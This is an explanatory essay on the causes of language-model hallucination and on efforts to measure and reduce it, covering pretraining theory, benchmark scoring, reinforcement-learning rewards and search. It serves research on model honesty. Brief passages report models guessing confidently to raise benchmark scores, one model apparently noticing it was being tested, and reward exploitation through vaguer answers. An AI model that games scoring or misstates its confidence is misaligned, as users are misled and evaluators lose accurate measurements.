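In *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, Catalini describes AI research as "instantly benchmarked, self-grading". This fits some parts of the work reasonably well but others poorly.

| Part of the work | Available measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Making training code faster | A clock and correctness checks | Whether the gain holds in a full-sized run |
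| Improving pretraining | Loss on unseen text | Abilities that come from later training |
| Finding better training methods | Benchmark scores of small models | Whether the method works on large models |
| Writing good code | Tests and automated review | Rare failures, and code that is hard to maintain |
| Choosing important questions | Experts' opinions | Whether the answer will turn out to matter |
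| Making models safe | Tests for known kinds of failure | Failures that nobody has thought to test for |

Speed and loss are the easiest to measure, though measuring a full-sized model's loss requires training it first. AlphaEvolve searched for improvements in this category, where a program can score each candidate.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted and largely preserved the models' general abilities. Anthropic cautions that such tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in the real world, and it hasn't checked whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

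Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents their system produced, but they warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety, a self-improving system could become less safe over successive generations while its score rises. Even a small risk per change adds up. If each change that a loop keeps has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that the tests can't detect, the chance of at least one such fault after 80 such changes is 55%.

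## Why models invent facts they cannot check

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with a test in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai could have corrected each one immediately, so models also invent facts that are easy to check.

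Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace invented facts to pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. Their statistical argument would hold even if the training text contained no false statements. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

### The Is-It-Valid task

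The argument starts from a task called Is-It-Valid, which is to tell valid responses from errors in a mixed test set. Every plausible response a model might give belongs either to a set V of valid responses, which includes "I don't know", or to a set E of errors. Half of the test set consists of valid responses, each appearing in proportion to its frequency in the training text. The other half consists of errors picked at random.

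A language model can do this task without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every response. Write |E| for the number of possible errors. If the model gives a response a probability above 1/|E|, that counts as a verdict of "valid", and anything lower counts as "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that for any model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

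- The error rate is the chance that a response the model produces is an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of the Is-It-Valid test set on which the model's verdict is wrong.
- |V| ÷ |E| is the number of valid responses divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own responses fall above the threshold and how often responses in the training text do.

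Suppose people ask a model for the birthdays of strangers who don't appear in its training text, and leave "I don't know" aside for now. The training text gives no basis for favouring any date, so the model gives each of the 365 a probability of 1/365. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and every date falls just below it. The model therefore labels every response an error, including the valid ones that make up half the test set, so its misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

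The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half test set. Suppose 30% of the responses in the training text fall below the model's threshold. They make up 15% of the test set, and the model misclassifies all of them. If δ is zero, the model's own responses also fall below the threshold 30% of the time. Few of those can be valid, because there are only |V| valid responses and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. So nearly all of that 30% must be errors, which is twice the 15% that the model misclassified. The model also produces each error above the threshold more than twice as often as that error appears in the test set.

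The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose 60% of a model's responses fall above the threshold, but only 50% of the responses in the training text do. Scaling down the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by the same factor would then lower the pretraining loss, so a well-trained model should have little of this imbalance left. OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge, since the model that guessed strangers' birthdays had a δ of zero even though it was almost always wrong.

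### Facts that appear only once

A model can recognise a misspelt word in a sentence nobody has written before because spelling follows patterns, but a birthday doesn't follow from anything else about a person. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with pet photos. Given millions of labelled photos, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but labelling the photos with birthdays won't teach it to work out a new pet's birthday.

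*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, estimates how many facts, such as birthdays, a model has missed in training, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text states a birthday 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements concern people whose birthday appears only once. Turing's method gives a 20% chance that the next birthday statement concerns somebody new, because a sample in which many names appear only once has probably missed many others. A calibrated model has to guess in those cases and is wrong 364 times in 365. It should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

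The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, places the unavoidable errors on birthdays the model never saw, not on those it saw once. The once-seen birthdays only indicate how many are missing from the training data. A model that memorised every birthday it saw and picked a date at random for everyone else would come close to the minimum error rate. Country capitals appear so often that almost none are seen only once, and models rarely get them wrong.

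The formal guarantee is weaker than "about 20%" suggests. If s is the once-seen share and N is the number of training examples, then with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

With s at 20% and δ at zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion. Turing's estimate may be accurate for smaller samples, but the bound doesn't prove that.

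The theorem also assumes that the training text has no errors, each fact has one possible wording, the right answers are random and unrelated to one another, and users' questions follow the same mix as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect false statements and multiple wordings to raise the error rate. A different mix of questions could raise or lower it. For example, if users ask mostly about celebrities, fewer of their questions will be about birthdays missing from the training text.

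Some well-known hallucinations don't fit the once-seen estimate. Models have often invented references to books and articles, although a publication usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Letter counting is a similar case. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one D.

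Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the once-seen share affects the rate of false statements. They trained very simple models on 10,000 statements about films, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. The models predicted each item only from the one before it, so they could easily combine details of two films. As the once-seen share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theory allows this slower rise because calibration also got worse. The strength of the relationship varied a good deal between kinds of model, so the once-seen share poorly predicts a particular model's error rate.

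They also deliberately made some models overconfident by repeating a few training examples. With T5-small, a small language model that they trained on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition raised hallucinations, while early repetition lowered them by 8% to 10%. The T5 result fits the theory's prediction that worse calibration can mean fewer errors. But the models weren't told whom to write about, so they could have improved by writing more often about the people they had seen most in training, which wouldn't help a user who asks about someone else.

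### Two meanings of "hard to verify"

In verifier's law, a claim is hard to verify if an outside check takes a lot of time or money. In the theorem, a claim is hard to verify if a model can't learn from its training text to tell whether the claim is true. A claim can be hard to verify in one sense and easy in the other.

| | Cheap to check from outside | Expensive to check from outside |
|---|---|---|
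| A model can learn to recognise the truth | Paris is the capital of France | Smoking causes lung cancer, which took decades to establish but which countless texts repeat |
| A model can't learn to recognise the truth | The birthday of a stranger listed in a public register | What a shopkeeper ate on a particular day in 1850 |

Pretraining should lead models to invent facts in the bottom row, however easy or hard those facts are to check externally. This is why models still invent birthdays, which are easy to look up. The difficulty of checking statements therefore does not explain where these errors come from.

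The difficulty of checking matters later, when developers try to train the errors away. Pretraining text doesn't come with labels marking which statements are true, as OpenAI notes, but a trainer can add them afterwards. This is easy for birthdays, because an answer key is enough. This training can't teach the model birthdays that are missing from the key, but it can teach the model to answer "I don't know" when a name is unfamiliar, provided that the scoring makes abstaining worthwhile.

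Open-ended writing is much harder to mark. One biography may contain dozens of factual claims, and a trainer who can't afford to have people check them all will probably use a model judge. If the judge has no reference answer and can't search for one, it has to rely on its own training text, and it will have missed many of the same one-off facts. It can then pass an invented birthday, and may even give credit for it if it rewards detail. When outside checks are too expensive, the judge therefore has the same problem that the theorem describes.

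Some theoretical work supports the idea that a good enough outside check would solve this. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2018 algorithm by Hanneke and colleagues that trains a language model by asking a judge, such as a person, whether responses are valid. The algorithm minimizes hallucinations with a reasonable amount of data, but it needs an impractical amount of computation.

### Recognising a fact before producing it

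If models could recognise true statements that they can't yet produce, they might catch some of their own false claims. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied this generation-verification gap by inventing 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. No model could have seen these facts in earlier training data, so the researchers could control exactly how often each one appeared in training.

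The experiments used models from four families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama) in two sizes, one with 3 to 4 billion weights and the other with 11 to 14 billion. The models were trained on text that stated each fact in ten different ways. They then had to produce the answer to a question ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?"), accept the right answer when shown it, and reject a wrong one.

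All the models learned to recognise the invented facts before they could produce them. At one stage they judged answers with accuracy well above chance but could produce almost none of the facts. This gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi model. The training loss fell steadily the whole time, so a developer watching only the loss would miss the gap. After further training on unrelated facts from Wikipedia, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

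The researchers then changed the answers. After training on the new versions, the models produced the new answer and almost never the old one. However, they accepted both when asked to judge them. The new text had not included a statement that the old answer was wrong, and real updates seldom include one either. For example, an article about a new chief executive may not mention the previous one. A model judge with this weakness would accept outdated statements.

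This experiment was small and used short, clean sentences, and the models learned the facts after pretraining, so Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families, which newer models have since overtaken. They asked about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. People write a lot about share prices, less about old basketball games and very little about old lottery draws. To make the false versions, the researchers changed the index by up to 2%, the scores by up to ten points and two of the five main lottery numbers.

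| Model | Produces the right answer | Accepts a true answer | Rejects a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |

The figures are averages over the three subjects. Random guessing would score 50% in each of the last two columns but almost nothing in the first, so the columns aren't directly comparable. The pattern still matches the experiment. The models could both produce and recognise recent, widely reported facts, but they could often recognise older or more obscure ones without being able to produce them. For lottery numbers, a gap between the two abilities remained in every year. More reasoning effort barely changed the share of right answers, as expected if the models lacked a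 fact and couldn't work it out.

A model's ability to recognize correct answers can be useful when someone else supplies the candidates. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If two people gave different scores and one was right, the model would accept only the right score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one about 2% of the time.

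It is less clear whether a model can use this ability on its own answers. Song and colleagues found almost no gain when models filtered their own answers to trivia questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those models had seen the facts often enough for the gap to close. The two tests may also differ in difficulty. A model may detect a randomly altered score more easily than one it has just invented, because it already rated the invented score as likely.

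The lottery questions also distinguish not knowing an answer from inventing one. New York State publishes the winning numbers, so anyone can check an answer in seconds. None of the Gemini models could produce more than a few of the numbers drawn before 2010. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to refuse to answer, while the smaller Gemini models gave wrong numbers, although all of them could recall about equally little. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes seemed to detect that it was being tested for hallucinations, which complicates the comparison. None of the models refused when asked to judge an answer, even for draws on which they were close to guessing.

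### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models don't have to hallucinate, though some writers have concluded from results like the theorem that they always will. They point out that a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions these cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. In a talk with the same title as the preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala adds that nothing in principle prevents post-training from reducing the hallucination rate to zero.

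The theorem allows this because a model that abstains more than its training text does is no longer calibrated. Suppose the text answers 70% of questions about strangers' birthdays and says "I don't know" to the other 30%. A calibrated model will also abstain 30% of the time and will invent a date in nearly all the remaining 70%. Adding a few more abstentions to the training text therefore won't eliminate the invented dates. If post-training teaches the model to abstain every time, δ rises to 0.7, the bound falls below zero and the model makes no errors.

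The database example shows that a system can avoid hallucination, but that kind of system would be of little use for most of what people ask. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid responses or fail to produce some valid ones. A general assistant can avoid all errors by abstaining often enough, but unless it can tell exactly which of its answers are right, it will also withhold some right ones. Knowing when to abstain can be easier than knowing the answer. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so, while a model that knows a little has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

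Another objection is that the bound is partly circular, because the misclassification rate comes from the model's own probabilities and so isn't an independent measure of how hard a subject is. This doesn't matter for random facts such as birthdays, because provably no model does better than chance on the ones it never saw. But for most claims in an essay, nobody knows how well the best possible model could recognise the truth, and nobody can count the possible errors. The main bound is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, where |V| ÷ |E| is 1. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions, which covers yes-or-no questions if the model can't abstain.

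The theorem also has little bearing on the models people use, because post-training can change calibration a great deal. It explains why a pretrained model starts out inventing facts. To explain why finished models still do it, Kalai and colleagues point to the tests developers use to compare models, most of which score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

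## Measured hallucination rates and attempts to lower them

Suppose a model's best guess at a birthday has a 10% chance of being right. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores 0.1 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing raises the expected score whenever it has any chance of being right, so developers who choose between models by such scores will tend to favour models that guess.

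### Penalties for wrong answers

A penalty can make abstaining worthwhile. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average:

score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one that is 70% likely loses 0.2. Giving t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

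Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, a grader following the guidelines might give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10 because it is unhelpful, and give 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains some invented facts.

Another test compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one version, the models received only the question. In the other, they were also told to make their best guess if unsure.

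| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. The two models therefore knew about the same amount, and o4-mini made many more false statements because it was more willing to guess. GPT-5-mini also chose well when to abstain, since it was right on about 43% of the questions it answered by choice but on only about 9% of its extra guesses.

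### Telling models the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust to the penalty for wrong answers. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They also tested a simple self-check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores when a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point.

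| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, but when the penalty was 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the self-check, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose but still overestimated how often they were right.

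The experiment also shows why a developer might reject a method that reduces errors. When the question included no scoring rule, the self-check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. The self-check would therefore make the model look worse on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

These results come from instructing models that were already trained, so they don't show what would happen if developers used such penalties in training. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

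### Two ways to rank models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. It has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and models answer without tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which told models to answer only if they were confident. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong, while a reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted. The benchmark has two measures besides accuracy:

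hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of, for example, declining to answer, on the questions it doesn't get right. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%.

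In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The 12-point gap means about 12% of its answers were wrong. It failed to give a fully right answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate was about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models with at least 45% accuracy (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). Carbon's own accuracy was therefore at least 45%, and probably no higher than about 66%, because a higher accuracy would have given it one of the top three net scores, which all went to versions of Fable 5.2. The table shows what these limits imply for 1,000 questions.

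| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if its accuracy is 45% | 450 | 23 | 527 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if its accuracy is 66% | 660 | 14 | 326 |

Voss writes that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but as a share of all questions the figure is about 1.4% to 2.3%.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is less than about 1.2 times the reward for a right answer, Fable 5.2 scores higher for every accuracy in Carbon's possible range. If it is more than about 3.5 times the reward, Carbon scores higher even at 45% accuracy. A penalty of 3.5 times the reward corresponds to a user who wants an answer only if it is at least 78% likely to be right.

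The amount of reasoning may also affect the hallucination rate. When Carbon launched in October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Carbon hallucinated more than Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon. In the December figures both are at 4%, but Carbon was tested at medium reasoning and Argon at high.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had the third-lowest rate in December, at 8%. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

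The hallucination rate is also a poor guide to how far to trust the answers a model does give. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate, while GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and an 81% rate. Haiku therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%, but this was mostly because Haiku answered fewer questions. When the models did answer, Haiku was wrong about 58% of the time and GPT-5 about 56%.

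### Whether training on checkable answers increases guessing

Ordinary RLVR can encourage guessing in the same way as a test without penalties. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a factual question, of which two are right, ten are wrong and four say "I don't know". With GRPO, the attempts get these advantages:

| Attempt | Right earns 1, others 0 | Right earns 1, "I don't know" 0, wrong −1 |
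|---|---|---|
| Right | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.71 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages abstaining and inventing an answer equally. If none of the sixteen attempts is right, the model learns nothing about whether to abstain. With a penalty of 1, training favours abstention in both cases. It discourages abstention only when the model gives more right answers than wrong ones, which is the same 50% threshold.

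OpenAI's results from April 2025 suggested that this might be happening in practice. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, the company's system card reported 47% accuracy and a 16% hallucination rate for its earlier reasoning model, o1. The newer o3 had 59% accuracy and a 33% hallucination rate, and the smaller o4-mini had 36% and 48%. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, and so more right and more wrong ones. If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 attempted about 63% of them and o3 about 92%, but o3 was also wrong on a larger share of its attempts, 36% compared with 25%.

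That comparison can't show that RLVR was the cause, because OpenAI had also trained o1 with reinforcement learning and the models differed in other ways. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) gives more direct evidence by comparing models before and after such training. Its test problems look like ordinary mathematics but can't be solved, for instance because a necessary number is missing. Standard reinforcement learning reduced models' refusal rate on these problems by more than 80%. When 10% of the training problems were unsolvable, with "I don't know" as the right response, models regained much of their tendency to decline and lost little accuracy on solvable problems.

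The effect therefore seems to come from what the training rewards, which developers can change. Recent models support this. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3 Pro had 56% accuracy and a net score of 16, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 55% and 33. Wrong answers thus fell from about 40% of all questions to 22%, while accuracy barely changed.

Claude has improved in both respects. According to Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 had 67% accuracy and a net score of 43, so about 24% of its answers were wrong. Fable 5.2 halved that share on the revised benchmark, even though the revision removed the easiest questions. Memorising the published questions is unlikely to explain these gains, since net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

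These companies kept using reinforcement learning, so heavy use of it doesn't have to make finished models hallucinate more. But the scores can't show which part of the training reduced the number of wrong answers. The share of wrong answers also still differs a good deal between companies. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.5 at 57% accuracy with a net score of 20, which implies that it answered about 37% of the questions wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 22% wrong at the time.

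Guessing is sometimes acceptable when the answer can be tested. A coding agent can run a doubtful solution and discard it if it fails, but a user who asks for a date usually has no test to run on the answer.

### Rewarding abstention and accuracy

*TruthRL* (2025) trains models with a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this reduced hallucinations by 28.9% and improved a combined truthfulness score by 21.1%. Training requires an answer key for each question, but the trained model can decide whether to abstain without one.

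Long answers have no answer key. As one substitute, a program can search for documents about an answer's claims, and a judge model can compare the claims with those documents. The reward then depends on evidence from outside the judge model's memory.

A model can exploit this kind of reward by making fewer claims to avoid false ones. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that models trained only for factual accuracy did this by giving less detailed or less relevant answers. Adding rewards for detail and relevance fixed most of the problem. Across six benchmarks, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points while answers became 23% more detailed, with no loss in overall helpfulness.

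*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if the search finds no errors in the response and 0 if it finds any. Suppose an answer makes twenty claims and two are false. A reward equal to the share of true claims would be 0.9, and the model could raise it to 0.93 by adding ten easy, true claims without removing either error. The all-or-nothing reward stays at 0 until the model removes both errors.

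This reward reduced hallucinations in Qwen3 models' open-ended answers by 39.3%. The models also learned to abstain on short questions, giving 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, which asks about facts of varying popularity, and 21.7% fewer on the science questions of GPQA. Their mathematics, coding and instruction-following did not get worse. A graded version of the reward improved accuracy but somewhat reduced quality.

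An empty answer also contains no errors, so the all-or-nothing reward has to be combined with something that discourages empty answers, such as the penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Even then, a model that learns to say "I don't know" will sometimes say it when its guess would have been right, and a user who could easily have checked that guess loses a useful answer. No single reward suits both that user and one who will act on the answer without checking it.

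### Looking facts up

Search helps with facts that are rare in the training text. A birthday that appears there only once is hard for a model to recall, but if a search finds a page that gives the date, the model only has to copy it.

Models have been getting better at using search. On Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmarks (2025), Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions where both models could search, and 35% fewer on questions they answered from memory. The 55% therefore measures progress in using search, not the benefit of having it.

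Jackson and colleagues point out that a model still needs some background knowledge to search well, for example to recognise what an acronym refers to. It must also detect when it lacks the answer. A model that is confident in a wrong answer is unlikely to look it up, so training a model to abstain could also help it decide when to search.

A model can misreport a document even when it has the whole text. Voss cites a July 2026 test by the company Vectara in which 7% of GPT 5.4's simple summaries and 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's contained hallucinations. The rarity of a fact can't explain these errors, because the models were given every fact they needed.

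Even a small error rate produces many false claims when a system has many users. Google's AI Overviews, which answer a query above the usual search results, had more than two billion monthly users by July 2025, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). If each user read one overview a month and 1% of overviews contained a false claim, people would read 20 million false claims a month. Voss reports that in May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for harmful hallucinations in AI Overviews, treating the text as the company's "own statement".

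### Long answers and legal citations

A long answer gives a model more chances to be wrong. If each claim has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, a memo with 50 claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one false one. The memo also takes much longer to check than a one-line answer. At two minutes per claim, a reader would need an hour and 40 minutes.

Some benchmarks now penalize hallucinations strictly. Artificial Analysis runs a version of the legal AI company Harvey's benchmark, with 120 tasks from legal practice. Judges compare each piece of work with the task's source documents, and a single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other criterion. Judges can do this because the documents come with the task, whereas a lawyer who asks an open question about the law would have to find the relevant documents before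 checking the answer.

Invented citations are much easier to catch, since anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case by name, but people don't always check. Voss cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions for filings that included 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. The count isn't an error rate, because it also rises when more lawyers use AI or more judges look for mistakes.

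A citation can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Voss describes an October 2026 comparison of AI platforms by the marketing firm First Page Sage, in which the three lowest-ranked platforms made errors in their citations more often than in their answers. Platforms there that declined more questions hallucinated less overall.

### Rarity, scoring and the cost of checking

Voss gives hallucination rates of 3% to 7% for summaries, which a reader can compare with the original, and above 60% in some clinical and legal studies, where checking takes a specialist. The gap may not be due to the difficulty of checking, because the tests used different models, questions and definitions of hallucination, and clinical and legal questions also tend to involve rarer facts.

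The better-controlled comparisons suggest that hallucination rates depend on how answers are scored and how rare the facts are. Every AA-Omniscience question has a short reference answer, so the questions are all about equally easy to grade, yet models' hallucination rates range from 4% to around 90%. GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% on the same questions when the instructions encouraged guessing. The evidence for rarity comes mainly from the theory of pretraining and from tests on lottery numbers and old basketball scores, which models recall poorly although anyone can look them up.

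The effort needed to check claims matters more for removing hallucinations than for causing them. When researchers used search to make long answers less work to check, they could train models to make fewer false claims. This is good evidence that some errors had remained because checking took too much work, though it doesn't show how many of the errors in today's leading models remain for that reason.

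Measuring how checking affects hallucination would require facts that are equally rare but checked at different rates. Researchers could use invented facts, like the imaginary diseases and cures that Davidson and colleagues used. They could state every fact equally often in the training text, then check all the model's answers about one group of facts and only one in a hundred about another, with the same penalty for errors. If the model later invented more answers about the second group, the difference would be due to the checking.
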